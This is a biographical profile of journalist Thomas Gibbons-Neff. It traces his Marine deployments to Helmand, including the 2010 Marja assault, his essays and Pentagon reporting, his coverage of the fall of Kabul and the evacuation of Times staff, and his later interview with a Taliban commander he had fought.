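# Thomas Gibbons-Neff: From Marine Infantryman to New York Times War Correspondent

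## What did Gibbons-Neff do as a Marine in Afghanistan?

Thomas Gibbons-Neff is an American journalist and former Marine infantryman. He served from 2007 to 2011 and deployed to Afghanistan in 2008 and 2010. He then studied English at Georgetown University, and by 2015 he was back in Afghanistan as a reporter for The Washington Post. He joined The New York Times in 2017 and its Kabul bureau in 2020. He was about to become bureau chief when Terry Gross interviewed him in January 2022 for Fresh Air's *This Marine-turned-journalist interviewed the Taliban commander he had fought against*. He was later the Times's Ukraine correspondent, as Nieman Storyboard's *A New York Times profile of a Ukranian sniper* identifies him, and since late 2024 he has written about American gun culture. In Middle East Forum's *Why Does The New York Times Whitewash the Taliban?*, Davood Moradian calls him a former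 Times correspondent and dates his latest return to Afghanistan to May 2026. Generation Jihad discussed the article from that trip in *Seeking forgiveness from the Taliban*, a podcast episode released in July 2026.

### Enlistment and the first deployment

The United States invaded Afghanistan in late 2001, after al-Qaeda carried out the attacks of 11 September, because the Taliban, the Islamist movement that governed the country, had sheltered the group. The invasion overthrew the Taliban within weeks, but they regrouped and fought a long insurgency against the new government and the foreign troops supporting it. Helmand, a southern province where farmers grow much of the country's opium poppy, became one of the most violent places in the war.

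Gibbons-Neff was in eighth grade on 11 September 2001. In a Times essay, *A Marine Looks Back at His Battles in Afghanistan* (2019), he wrote that he knew that day he would join the military, as the men in his family had. His father commanded patrol boats as a Navy officer in Vietnam, and both grandfathers fought in the Second World War. He also told Fresh Air that he joined because he was short, came from a well-to-do Connecticut suburb, and felt he had something to prove. He said he understood nothing about the war when he signed up.

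Gibbons-Neff enlisted in 2006, at the end of his last year of high school, according to his account in *11 years after trying to kill each other, ex-marine meets Talib again* (2021). *Thomas Gibbons-Neff*, his author page on the national-security website War on the Rocks, and a contributor's note at The Daily Beast both list his service with 1st Battalion, 6th Marines as between 2007 and 2011. Writers usually supply such notes themselves, so the two pages are probably not independent sources. The dates are consistent if he enlisted in 2006 and joined the battalion the following year, and he remembers meeting his first roommate in the barracks in 2007.

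Gibbons-Neff was a corporal at Marja in February 2010. By 2013, when he was a student, Georgetown University's *Thomas Gibbons-Neff, English Major and Marine* listed him as a sergeant and rifleman, so he must have been promoted after the battle.

In 2008 the battalion went to Garmsir, a district in southern Helmand where British troops and the Taliban had fought each other to a stalemate. Gibbons-Neff has said much less about this deployment than about his second. He told Fresh Air that there was certainly fighting, but nothing near the scale or pace of 2010. One night during a sandstorm, a Marine on radio watch woke the others by shouting that Navy commandos had killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. The rumour was false, but Gibbons-Neff remembers wondering whether it meant they could all go home. He thinks the people shooting at them in Helmand were local Taliban and, probably,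 farmers with grievances, with no connection to al-Qaeda. He made this judgment years later, and he admits that he left Afghanistan knowing very little about the country.

### The surge and the plan for Marja

On 1 December 2009, President Obama announced at West Point, the US Army's academy, that he was sending 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan. The surge, as this increase was called, followed a doctrine of counterinsurgency, which meant driving armed groups out of an area and then winning over its residents with security, roads, schools and a working local government. Gibbons-Neff and the other Marines watched the speech and understood that it involved them. By early January the battalion was in Helmand. A photograph from II MEF, the battalion's parent command, shows its members on patrol near the villages around Marja on 21 January, three weeks before the assault.

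Marja was the first big target. About 4,000 Marines had pushed into the Helmand River valley the previous summer, but this farming district near the provincial capital had stayed under Taliban control. The Taliban taxed its residents, ran its courts and took a share of the poppy income. US commanders regarded it as the last Taliban stronghold in central Helmand. They named the attack Operation Moshtarak, from a Dari word for "together". About 15,000 Afghan, American, British and other troops took part across the area. Drew (2011) reported in *Marjah security tightens, Marines push progress* that the Pentagon's stated purpose was to assert authority in central Helmand and to let the Afghan government demonstrate its commitment to the people living there.

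The commanders publicised the operation for weeks, partly hoping that Taliban fighters would leave before it began. Aircraft dropped leaflets telling residents not to let the Taliban into their homes, and hundreds of families fled. The troops were to land on 12 February, but the operation started a day late while Afghan officials made a last attempt to negotiate. Marine commanders expected to meet between 400 and 1,000 insurgents in a town of 80,000 people, according to *Bombs Slow U.S. Advance in Afghan Town*, a news report from the first days of the operation.

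Gibbons-Neff wrote in the 2019 essay that Marja was a scatter of hamlets among poppy fields rather than a town. An American agricultural project had laid out the land decades before. The difference between hamlets and a town mattered to the Marines because their leaders had prepared them for something like Falluja, the Iraqi city that Marines took street by street in 2004. Their battalion commander promised them "pages of history", and Gibbons-Neff and his friends felt they had won a lottery.

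### The first day at Koru Chareh

At 22, Gibbons-Neff led a team of six other Marines and a Navy corpsman, the medic who accompanies Marines into combat. In the 2021 article he wrote of "seven other Marines", evidently counting the corpsman as one. An infantry team is a handful of people who walk, take cover and shoot together. Its leader decides where each of them goes and which direction each watches, and reports to the platoon's leaders.

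Jones (2022) recounted in *12 Years Since Marjah* that more than 60 helicopters landed the assault force a few hours before sunrise on 13 February. Gibbons-Neff landed with more than 250 other troops near Koru Chareh, a village close to the centre of the district. By his account, the engineers left the helicopter first, hauling explosives. As he followed, his rifle caught a crew member standing on the ramp, and both men fell into a muddy field. The Marines were still wading through it when the next flight of helicopters landed almost on top of them.

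The team moved north to an abandoned mud-brick pump house and climbed onto the roof. It was very cold, and nothing happened. One of the younger Marines asked whether the whole deployment would be so uneventful. Then a voice came over the mosque's loudspeaker. The team had no interpreter, but Gibbons-Neff remembers that the mullah sounded furious and was yelling more than praying. The shooting started soon afterwards, and within half an hour of the young Marine's question the team was taking fire from three directions.

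The company wanted a two-storey building on the edge of the village as a command post. The Marines fought their way to it and occupied it. There, a Taliban marksman hit two of Gibbons-Neff's teammates, Matt Tooker and Matt Bostrom, with a burst of fire. They sat bandaged on the steps, smiling from the painkillers, until a helicopter evacuated them. One of the engineers was dead by noon, and several other Marines were wounded that day. The shooting went on for a few days.

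Other records support the outline of this account well. II MEF (2010) published a photograph with a caption identifying Marines of the battalion's Bravo Company taking cover in the first few hours of fighting on 13 February. *Three long days, nights* (Clark, 2010), a Marine Corps account of the battalion's first 72 hours, includes a photograph from the same day of a squad leader in another company looking for the insurgents who had just opened fire. A military correspondent who flew in with Bravo Company later wrote for Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the helicopters landed in the dead of night.

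Two accounts also support the quiet start. In the February 2010 news report, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Christmas, who commanded 3rd Battalion, 6th Marines, said that helicopters carrying one of his own companies met no resistance and that the fighting began as the Marines spread out from the landing zone. Joe Hardebeck, Bravo Company's senior corpsman, told Jones about an unnerving silence followed by "a barrage of firepower" from both sides. Hardebeck was speaking twelve years after the event, so the colonel's statement is the better evidence. Gibbons-Neff wrote that in that small village it felt as if his unit was fighting the entire country alone, but Christmas reported gun battles in at least four areas of the town.

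The smaller details, which are the fall from the ramp, the pump house and the question about boredom, rest on Gibbons-Neff's memory. Mullah Abdul Rahim Gulab, a Taliban commander he interviewed in 2021, also recalled the helicopters and the prayers before the shooting, but Gulab's account was published through Gibbons-Neff, so it cannot count as a separate record. Gibbons-Neff's own accounts from 2019, 2021 and 2022 agree on every point of substance.

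### February to July 2010

After the first battle, the Marines turned to patrolling, and sometimes found roadside bombs before they went off. They tried to stop the poppy harvest, built wells and tidied a park around the mosque, where they put up a freshly painted bench although the imam favoured the Taliban. In *A Marine Looks Back at His Battles in Afghanistan*, Gibbons-Neff writes bluntly about the harm they did. Charlie Company, from the same battalion, fired a rocket into the wrong house and killed a family of four, and the Americans gave cash to the surviving relatives. He thought that most people in Marja hated the Marines for the deaths and the wrecked homes, and for arriving by helicopter and telling them to respect a government in Kabul that they cared little about.

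He was equally critical of the Afghan Army. NATO presented the operation as Afghan-led, but Gibbons-Neff remembers Afghan soldiers who were often high on hashish and who the Marines feared might shoot them. He saw only the soldiers around him, so his account is limited evidence about the Afghan force as a whole, but those soldiers were far from the reliable ally that American generals were describing in public.

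In March a roadside bomb wounded Brett, Gibbons-Neff's first roommate in the Marines, in the face and legs. Metal from the blast also hit a lance corporal named Willis in the back, but he did not notice for five minutes. The evacuation helicopter could not land at first because the armed helicopters that should have covered it were escorting someone else. The Marines on the ground suspected it was a visiting general or diplomat but never found out. The pilots eventually landed without cover, and Brett survived.

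Brandon, a friend who had been Gibbons-Neff's first platoon commander, died in May, and Josh, a close friend from his platoon, died about a week later. Gibbons-Neff went home in July. The following year, HBO released a documentary about Bravo Company's part in the battle.

### "Government in a box"

Clearing the Taliban out of Marja was meant to be only the first step. General Stanley McChrystal, the American who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, said before the attack that he had "a government in a box, ready to roll in". Officials had picked a governor for Marja and assembled a team of Afghan administrators to follow the troops. More than 1,900 police were standing by, and engineers were on hand for water and power. The plan was for residents to see courts, services and police arrive within days of the fighting, giving them a reason to prefer the government in Kabul to the Taliban.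 Commanders hoped to repeat the method elsewhere, starting with the much larger city of Kandahar.

It went badly from the start. The administration barely functioned, and about ninety days into the operation McChrystal called Marja a "bleeding ulcer". Military officials did not declare the fighting "essentially over" until December.

However, the district did become safer for a time. Drew, a Marine corporal writing for the military in September 2011, reported that security there was tightening. A military news service has a reason to report progress, but Gibbons-Neff, who has no such reason, also told Fresh Air that Marja was mostly secure for a few years while the Marines stayed. Together, the two accounts suggest that several thousand American and Afghan troops kept the Taliban out, and that the new local government contributed little.

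The Marines handed the district over to the Afghan Army around 2014, and by 2015 the Taliban had retaken nearly all of it. A few government outposts held on for years, surrounded by Taliban territory.

Gibbons-Neff argues that outsiders could not bring a completely new government into a rural district and expect it to match what the people there wanted. He also argues that the effort would have needed the same level of support for decades, whereas the Americans kept it up for a few months and moved on to the next district. A defender of the surge could accept the second point and conclude instead that the troops left too early. Nobody tried staying in Marja for decades, so we can't know whether that would have worked, but four or five years of foreign troops were not enough to leave behind a government able to hold the district by itself.

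The last outposts fell in July 2021, about two weeks before the Taliban entered Kabul. Gibbons-Neff had already concluded in the 2019 essay that "we lost Marja, our little part of the war," when Afghan soldiers still held the outposts.

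## How did a Marine veteran become a defense reporter?

Gibbons-Neff left the Marines in 2011 because he wanted four years at college. He arrived at Georgetown University, in Washington, that summer at 23 and majored in English. On the first morning of orientation, he learned that his best friend from the Marines had died. He went to the campus bar, ordered one whiskey for himself and one for his friend, and drank all morning. Through the window he watched the new students on their way to the welcome assemblies and despised them, and then he went to the assemblies drunk.

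He told this story in *For a Student Veteran, Graduation Is the Next Mission* (2012), a post for At War, a New York Times blog about military life. By then he was president of Georgetown's Student Veterans Association, and he wrote the post for other veterans who were starting college. Many of them complained that their classmates were ignorant about the war. Gibbons-Neff replied that nobody should expect an 18-year-old who is still learning to do laundry to know where Helmand is. The United States had fought for a decade with volunteers, so most Americans had no direct knowledge of the war. He thought veterans had a duty to describe it to them, since some of those classmates would one day decide whether to send the veterans' children to fight.

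Emma Stokien, a Georgetown graduate who had become a Marine intelligence officer, supported the argument in *Vets on Campus and the Civ-Mil Divide* (2014). She had started college with no interest in the military and first thought of joining after she met student veterans at a Marine Corps birthday party. Her story suggests that such conversations can change minds. But she had sought out veterans herself, and Gibbons-Neff was asking his readers to approach students who had not done so.

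### The Hoya and the Free Beacon

In April 2013, Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, published a column by Gibbons-Neff about the dating app Tinder. By September he was deputy editor of its new business page, and the paper named him staffer of the week after the page's second issue. He told the paper that he was there to learn and that younger colleagues humbled him every day. In late November he became executive editor for one semester.

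Gibbons-Neff kept a photograph of his squad from the 2008 deployment on his desk in The Hoya's office. In a short piece about the office, he wrote that he had discovered his passion for journalism there, and that "I left one unit and joined another." He was the paper's executive editor and was writing in its pages, so he was likely to describe it favorably. He had published essays about himself and his war in the Times and The Washington Post before he held any of these editing jobs, but at The Hoya he had to edit other people's work and put out a newspaper twice a week.

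He also wrote for the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news website. The stories it lists under his name are mostly reports on speeches, hearings and panel discussions in Washington, on subjects including the Syrian civil war, Iran's nuclear programme, the strength of the US Navy and a Senate fight over immigration. Others covered the FBI director's defence of collecting telephone records and a budget hearing held after Edward Snowden's leak from the National Security Agency, which dates them to about the summer of 2013. This was routine work, much of it about the officials and experts a military reporter has to know.

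Gibbons-Neff drew on his own service in at least one Free Beacon article, *New Book Examines Role of Women in Combat*, a review of a book opposing women in combat. He began it with a memory of Marja in May 2010, when he was attached to a unit that used a team of female Marines to talk to villagers. He wrote that the women did an admirable job, but that their presence clearly changed how an all-male infantry company worked.

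### Essays about the war

In April 2013 two brothers set off bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people. Gibbons-Neff considered Boston his hometown. The Washington Post published his response under the headline "I could justify fighting in Afghanistan — until the Boston bombing," and Georgetown University's English department recommended it to its readers. A newspaper in Qatar reprinted it as *Afghan war comes to US, in Boston* (2013).

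Gibbons-Neff explained that he had gone to Afghanistan believing his presence there would help prevent attacks on Americans at home, partly because anyone who wanted to kill Americans could more easily reach the Marines in Helmand than the United States. Then the surviving bomber reportedly told investigators that he and his brother had acted partly out of opposition to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Both lived in the United States and had not needed to travel to find American targets. If the war had given them a motive, Gibbons-Neff wrote, the old argument no longer made sense.

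He asked whether the war had made Americans less safe, though he did not say that it had, and whether the United States had created more enemies than it had killed or captured. He also wrote that if his sixteen months in Afghanistan had delayed the bombing by a single day, they would have been worth it. This concession is hard to reconcile with the headline. A war can prevent some attacks and provoke others, and one bombing is not enough evidence to tell which effect is larger. The essay is more convincing as an account of how he lost confidence in a justification he had relied on while fighting.

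President Hamid Karzai of Afghanistan had spoken at Georgetown that winter, and Gibbons-Neff had asked him what the deaths of his fellow Marines meant to Karzai and to Afghans. Karzai talked about 11 September and the war on terror but did not offer the thanks Gibbons-Neff would have liked.

That autumn he became a columnist for War on the Rocks. The site lists eleven of his columns between September 2013 and February 2014, including pieces on war films, video games, counterinsurgency and military pay. The most developed argument is in *Killing and the Drone Warrior* (2013), a reply to a GQ profile of Brandon Bryant, an airman who had helped to kill people by drone from a base in Nevada and was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

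The column begins in Marja in 2010, with Gibbons-Neff swatting flies while a Reaper, a large armed drone, kills two Taliban fighters with a missile. He accepts that killing always has the same physical result, but he thinks its moral weight depends on the method, and that the drone crew has the harder position in one respect. An infantryman kills while in danger, so he can tell himself that it was kill or be killed. He does it beside people he has trained with for months, and the whole platoon remembers it. When he goes home, the distance helps him separate the man who fought from the man who buys groceries. "Bryant kills alone," Gibbons-Neff wrote. Bryant faced no danger and drove home to his own bed after each shift, and his colleagues had an unspoken agreement not to discuss what they had done.

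He also compared how the two men had trained. Bryant took a ten-week course and then practised on a cardboard town in the desert. A Marine infantry unit trains individuals with their rifles first, then squads, platoons and companies, and finally the whole battalion, with live artillery and simulated mass casualties. Gibbons-Neff therefore proposed that the Air Force give drone crews some infantry training, arguing that they would understand the troops they supported and that the shared hardship would bring the crews closer together.

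The proposal addresses only half of the problem Gibbons-Neff identified. Training together might make it easier for a crew to talk, but they would still kill people while facing no danger themselves, then drive home for dinner. The evidence is also thin, since Gibbons-Neff relied on a magazine profile of one man and admitted that he did not know what operating a drone was like. He called Bryant a pilot, although the GQ passage he quoted is about a course for sensor operators, who control the aircraft's cameras and guide its missiles.

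In January 2014 Gibbons-Neff returned to the question of what the war had been for. Islamist fighters had just taken Falluja and parts of Ramadi, Iraqi cities that US troops had fought hard to secure, and another veteran, Paul Szoldra, had published an essay asking why his friends had died there. In *Why We Died* (2014), Gibbons-Neff expected the same to happen in Afghanistan. He told other veterans they had to accept that no political result would ever justify the deaths. He wrote that Josh and Brandon, the friends he lost in May 2010, had died for the Marines next to them, not for freedom or because of 11 September.

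This view is bleaker than the one in the Boston essay, where delaying one attack by a day would have been enough. But he ended the column by writing that his friends "died so we could make a difference", which restores some of the purpose he had just rejected. He called it an answer that veterans "must cling to" in order to survive, so he was describing what they needed to believe without offering evidence that it was true.

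### The Washington Post

Gibbons-Neff dates his start in journalism to about 2014 or 2015, when he began working for The Washington Post. He reported for the paper from Afghanistan in 2015, and that August he took part in a War on the Rocks podcast about infantry combat from the First World War to Ukraine.

Much of his work was about the US military. In early 2017 he was a regular guest on the New York public radio station WNYC, discussing a US raid in Yemen that had killed many civilians, the slow battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, and American airstrikes in Syria. On 7 March he discussed the Marine Corps, his former service. The Defense Department was investigating Marines who had shared nude photographs of female service members in a private Facebook group, and had not disclosed how many were under investigation.

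The Post also had him cover mass shootings, including the attacks in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015 and at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, in June 2016. The police misidentified the Orlando gunman's Sig Sauer MCX as an AR-15, the best-known American semi-automatic rifle, and reporters repeated the mistake.

The two rifles look alike, and both fire one shot for each pull of the trigger, but they reload differently. In a standard AR-15, gas from the fired cartridge travels back through a tube and pushes directly on the mechanism that loads the next round. In an MCX, the gas pushes a piston that moves the mechanism. The difference barely affected what the gunman could do, but it mattered to people who knew guns. In March 2025, Gibbons-Neff told The Reload, a news site about firearms, that readers had sent angry emails accusing journalists of wanting to demonise the AR-15.

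He said people could argue for days about whether an MCX counts as an "AR-15-style" rifle. He also thinks news organisations adopted that phrase partly in response to such complaints. The readers were right about the rifle, but their accusation about motive is weaker because repeating a police error is enough to explain the mistake.

By the time of the interview, Gibbons-Neff was covering gun culture for the Times, and he regarded terminology as the first thing that can make readers dismiss a reporter. He and his interviewer, Stephen Gutowski, discussed a more recent example, the killing of a UnitedHealthcare executive in New York in December 2024. A detective had speculated that the weapon was a Welrod, a quiet pistol that the user reloads by hand after each shot, and many outlets repeated the claim. Gutowski pointed out that the video showed a semi-automatic gun. Gibbons-Neff said that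 a reporter could write a million accurate stories and still lose readers through one mistake in the first hours of a closely watched case.

He does limit his precision, because newspaper articles are short. In one story he used both "silencer", the term in federal law, and "suppressor", which many gun owners prefer because the device does not make a gun silent. He would not spend 200 words explaining the difference.

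### The Pentagon beat

Gibbons-Neff joined the Times's Washington bureau in 2017 to cover the Pentagon, according to *NY Times adds to Afghan bureau* (Ahmed, 2022). This was his beat until he moved to Kabul in 2020.

His most detailed investigation from this period is an account of a battle in eastern Syria on 7 February 2018. The Times published it under his byline on 24 May. Eric Schmitt in Washington, Ivan Nechepurenko in St Petersburg and C.J. Chivers contributed reporting, and Kitty Bennett contributed research. The Australian broadcaster SBS reprinted it in full as *How a four-hour battle between Russian mercenaries and US commandos unfolded*.

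American troops were in Syria to fight the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of the country and of neighbouring Iraq. Russia was supporting President Bashar al-Assad's government, which was also fighting the group. The two powers were backing separate offensives on opposite sides of the Euphrates, and their commanders used special telephone lines to avoid a clash. The public already knew that one had happened. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had told senators in April that he had ordered the attacking force "to be annihilated". The Times added an account of the fighting on the ground, based on interviews and newly obtained documents.

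About 30 Delta Force soldiers and Army Rangers were with Kurdish and Arab allies at a small outpost beside a Conoco gas plant. Roughly 20 miles away, Green Berets and a platoon of Marine infantry were watching drone video. At 3 p.m. a Syrian government force began moving towards the plant, and by early evening it had more than 500 fighters and 27 vehicles. Around 10 p.m. a column of tanks and armoured vehicles turned towards the outpost. Half an hour later the attackers opened fire with tanks, artillery and mortars.

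For the first fifteen minutes US officials telephoned their Russian counterparts and urged them to stop the attack. When that failed, the Americans fired warning shots. Waves of drones, fighter jets, B-52 bombers, gunships and helicopters then struck the attackers for about three hours. Meanwhile some 16 Green Berets and Marines drove towards the plant in four armoured trucks with the headlights off, using thermal cameras to steer around shell craters and fallen power lines. Artillery fire stopped them short of the outpost at about 11.30 p.m., and they reached it at 1 a.m. The attackers began to retreat an hour later. No American was hurt, and one allied Syrian fighter was wounded.

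The evidence is strongest on what the Americans did and when, because the documents and officials were American, and weaker on the other side's losses. The documents contain an estimate of 200 to 300 dead. Russian officials at first said only that four Russian citizens, and perhaps dozens more, had been killed, while a Syrian officer said about 100 Syrian soldiers had died. Gibbons-Neff reported that the number was in dispute.

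He was also careful in identifying the attackers. In the documents they are a "pro-regime force". US military and intelligence officials told the Times that most were Russian mercenaries, probably from the Wagner Group, a private company that the Kremlin used for operations it did not want to acknowledge. American surveillance had also picked up Russian on the force's radios. The Russian military denied any involvement. US intelligence officials said that Wagner was in Syria to capture oil and gas fields for a share of the income. That would make a gas plant an obvious target, but Gibbons-Neff left open why the mercenaries had attacked this one.

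*How That Massive Battle Between US Troops And Russian Mercenaries In Syria Went Down*, on Task & Purpose, welcomed the new detail about a fight the Pentagon had said little about. Three weeks after publication, *Did Russia and America Almost Go to War in Syria?* (2018), in the foreign-policy magazine The National Interest, treated Gibbons-Neff's article as support for Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's statement that US forces had killed "a couple hundred Russians". The article does not establish that, because its estimate of 200 to 300 deaths covers the whole attacking force, including Syrians, and it gives no separate American estimate of Russian deaths.

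Special Forces soldiers who had been there later spoke to The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military. One of them, a former team sergeant who helped lead the trucks to the plant, called it the most chaotic battle he had ever seen. His testimony supports the Times's account of the relief force and, unlike the officials' statements in 2018, is firsthand.

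## What did Gibbons-Neff report as the Afghan war ended?

Gibbons-Neff moved to the Times's Kabul bureau in 2020. In February of that year, the United States signed a deal with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, promising to withdraw all US troops within 14 months. In April 2021 President Biden set a new deadline of 11 September. The Times had the largest Kabul bureau of any foreign newspaper that year, according to a staff announcement reprinted in Editor & Publisher's *Afghanistan*. Gibbons-Neff reported on subjects ranging from the sneakers Taliban fighters chose to the militias defending the country's highways.

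### The state of the Afghan forces

On 28 April 2021 Gibbons-Neff, Najim Rahim and C.J. Chivers published an investigation into whether Afghan soldiers and police could fight without American help. Fahim Abed, Asadullah Timory, Taimoor Shah, Farooq Jan Mangal and Zabihullah Ghazi contributed reporting from around the country. The team interviewed two dozen officials, officers and militia commanders. *Finalist*, a page from the Pulitzer Prizes, reproduces the investigation in full as part of the Times's shortlisted entry for the 2022 prize for international reporting.

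The article begins in the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif, where Gibbons-Neff was reporting. One evening in January the Taliban attacked a police outpost there, and the men inside radioed their captain for help. He promised more men and one can of machine-gun ammunition, which held 200 rounds, less than a minute's supply in heavy firing.

The reporters found similar problems elsewhere. On paper the Afghan forces had more than 300,000 members, but some police commanders left dead or absent officers on the rolls and kept their pay. One army corps had about half of its 16,000 troops. Monthly recruitment in the north had fallen from about 3,000 to 500 in a year. By the Times's conservative count, bombings and attacks were killing at least 287 soldiers and police a month. Taliban fighters often attacked at night with night-vision equipment. The Pentagon had stopped supplying it to some Afghan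 units because so much went missing or ended up for sale, so police sometimes burned brush to interfere with the Taliban's devices. In Helmand, soldiers tried to negotiate a safe exit from their base, and the Taliban demanded their weapons in return.

The article quoted Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who had called the Afghan military "a strong force" that same month, and the Afghan army chief, who gave an assurance that his troops would find a way to survive. It did not predict the outcome. The government fell less than four months later. If anything, the reporters had been cautious. In another article from the Pulitzer entry, Matthieu Aikins reported that the real strength of the forces was probably less than a third of the official figure, and that by early July only two of the army's seven corps still functioned. Aikins also admitted he had thought it too pessimistic to expect a collapse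 within six months of the US departure.

### The failed evacuation

On 14 August, Gibbons-Neff and Christina Goldbaum, a correspondent who had joined the Kabul team only weeks before, gathered the bureau's Afghan reporters, drivers and house staff to tell them that the Times was looking for ways to get them out. Many of them had no passports.

Gibbons-Neff and Mujib Mashal, a Times correspondent who grew up in Kabul, described the following days in a joint article on 23 December, which the Pulitzer Prizes also reproduce. They were writing about their own efforts, but they quoted voice and text messages from the time and included the recollections of two colleagues from the group.

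The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August. Helicopters took the Western staff to the military side of the airport, and the Afghan staff and their families went by road to the civilian side. The organisers expected American troops to secure both sides so that everyone could leave together. Mashal, who normally worked in New Delhi, was visiting his parents in Kabul and used the Wi-Fi at their house to coordinate the move.

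The Times found about 40 places on a charter flight to Ukraine. Abed led 37 colleagues and relatives to the plane, but the crew pushed the steps away and left with empty seats. The US military flew the Western staff to Qatar. The Afghan group spent the night at the airport, and their food and water ran out.

Mashal joined them in the morning with 40 loaves of bread. More than 100 people from other Western news organisations had attached themselves to the group by then. The Marines let only people with Western passports through to the military side. Gibbons-Neff contacted officers at the airport from a bunkhouse in Qatar, and senior leaders at US Central Command spoke to the Marines directly, but neither made any difference.

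Late that afternoon the Marines agreed to push the crowd back and open a path. The group put two little girls in bright red at the front so the Marines could recognise them. Before they could get through, Taliban fighters clearing the airfield charged into the line, swinging clubs and rifle butts and firing into the air. A driver broke his arm trying to hold back the stampede, and two teenage brothers went missing for hours. The families lost almost all their luggage and went home. The Marines put Rahim, who had become separated from them, on a flight to Qatar.

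That week, the publishers of the Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal wrote an open letter asking the Biden administration to help get their Afghan colleagues safely to a protected airport gate, The Intercept (2021) reported.

### The handover at the blue gate

Gibbons-Neff thought the Western staff had left too soon. On 17 August he flew back to Kabul on a military transport plane to be the group's liaison with the American forces. Columbia Journalism Review called his return "a remarkable display of solidarity". Mashal stayed in the city and worked with Qatari diplomats, who were negotiating with the Taliban. Goldbaum remained in Qatar, where she arranged transport and housing with American and Qatari officials and searched the refugee camps for Rahim.

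Qatar agreed to fly the group to Doha, and Mexico agreed to admit them, including those without passports, while they waited to enter the United States. On the evening of 18 August, 128 people gathered at the Serena Hotel, where the Taliban guarded the outside and Qatari security controlled the inside. They left at midnight in two buses. A Taliban commander led them in a pickup truck, with Mashal in the back.

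They could not reach their first destination, Abbey Gate, because of the crowd, which one Taliban fighter put at 20,000. The commander then tried the civilian entrance, but an armoured vehicle was blocking it and the man in charge of security was asleep and not answering his phone. A third gate belonged to an Afghan militia that reported to the CIA, and the Taliban escort did not want to go near it. Eventually the commander realised that the sleeping man was his subordinate and had someone wake him. The buses returned to the civilian entrance and got stuck in a narrow gateway. Mashal told everyone to get out and run, and about 20 strangers slipped in with them.

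Gibbons-Neff had meanwhile spoken to Colonel Eric Cloutier, who commanded the 24th Marine Expeditionary Unit, which Gibbons-Neff had deployed with in 2008. Cloutier found about 30 Marines to go with him to the wrecked domestic terminal. A dozen of them went as far as a blue gate but refused to enter Taliban-controlled ground. The Taliban guards would not approach either, because they expected the Marines to shoot. Mashal walked across with three fighters, telling Gibbons-Neff over the phone exactly how many people were coming. He also interpreted, because the Marines had nobody who could. The Marines' leader said his general had authorised the crossing. Men from both sides shook hands over the gate, and one of the fighters went back for the families.

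The written account dates this to the early hours of 19 August. Gibbons-Neff told Fresh Air from memory that it might have been the 20th, so the earlier date is more likely to be right. About ten hours after the handover, the group flew to Doha. They continued to Mexico City and then to Houston, where the US government admitted them on humanitarian parole, which let them stay temporarily.

The total passed 200 after a couple of later flights. Axios' *New book details NY Times' efforts to evacuate Afghan refugees* (2026) gives the same figure, based on a book co-written by Rebecca Blumenstein, a senior editor at the Times during the evacuation. Of the evacuees, 124 settled in the United States. That number is close to the size of the first group, so most of the later passengers probably went elsewhere.

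Gibbons-Neff had expected to feel the job was finished once his colleagues were on a plane. Five months later, he said the job never really ended and that he did not know how else to help them.

### Meeting Mullah Gulab

He went back to Afghanistan in October 2021. That autumn he reported on a ceremony at a Kabul hotel where Sirajuddin Haqqani, the Taliban's interior minister, praised suicide bombers in front of their families and promised the families money and perhaps land. Gibbons-Neff also interviewed people whom such bombers had injured or bereaved, and they thought the event was obscene.

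In November he drove to Marja with his Afghan colleague Yaqoob Akbary and the photographer Jim Huylebroek. The roads were busy and safe, though they still had craters from old bombs. The canals were dry, and drought threatened many farmers' incomes. The building where his wounded teammates had waited for a helicopter in 2010 was now a midwives' clinic, and he could only look at the steps through a gap in the door. He found that even as the economy collapsed, Afghans most valued being able to visit relatives without fear of a bomb or crossfire.

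Gibbons-Neff asked the district governor for fighters who had been in Marja in 2010, and the governor brought several, including Gulab. Gibbons-Neff had not planned to interview anyone he had fought, but as they went over places and dates, he realised that Gulab had fought at Koru Chareh on the morning Gibbons-Neff's unit landed there. He wrote that each had tried to kill the other, but was slightly more careful on Fresh Air, saying that they had "almost absolutely" shot at each other.

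Gulab had joined the Taliban in 2005, after losing two brothers in the fighting, and commanded about 60 men at Marja. He explained how they had exploited the rules that stopped foreign troops from killing unarmed people. When Americans came close, his fighters dropped their weapons and walked out to greet them. If the Americans asked where the Taliban were, the fighters said they did not know. Children and other villagers then collected the weapons and hid them at home until the men wanted them back. Children also watched the American posts and called Gulab's men when a patrol left.

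Gibbons-Neff's team had suspected some of this. They knew fighters abandoned their weapons but had assumed the men then left the area. They also believed children were following their boot prints into compounds and reporting the team's position, and they had argued about what to do if a child put all their lives at risk. The two sides' recollections support each other on the basic methods. How common the methods were is less certain, because Gulab was a victorious commander chosen by a Taliban governor and was speaking in front of about ten of his comrades.

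### Should he have told Gulab?

Gibbons-Neff ended the article by admitting that he had wanted to tell Gulab he had been a Marine and was sorry, but had said nothing. In the comments, many readers asked why.

He explained on Fresh Air why he stayed silent. He and his Afghan colleague had agreed beforehand that the colleague would nudge him if it felt safe to speak, and the colleague never did. The Taliban in the room were armed, and the war had ended only in August. Even if the men present took the news well, others might hear of it and react differently.

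*Ethical Journalism*, The New York Times' staff handbook, states in an edition that was online in 2019 that "Staff members should disclose their identity to people they cover", and forbids them to pose as police officers, lawyers or anyone else while working as journalists. Both rules appear to be about concealing that one is a reporter. Gibbons-Neff probably complied with them, since he came to Gulab openly as a journalist and asked for the Taliban's view of the battle.

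In the same section, however, the Times promises to treat sources as fairly and openly as readers. It told readers in the article's opening lines that the interviewer had fought against Gulab, but Gulab did not know this when he agreed to talk. If he had known, he might have refused, or spoken less freely about deceiving Marines. Gibbons-Neff fell short of that standard. The handbook allows some exceptions on identity, such as for restaurant critics and for correspondents entering countries that bar journalists, but none covers an interview like this one. The handbook also describes its provisions as broad principles, and staff are supposed to consult an editor when in doubt. Gibbons-Neff did not say in the article or on the programme whether he had done so.

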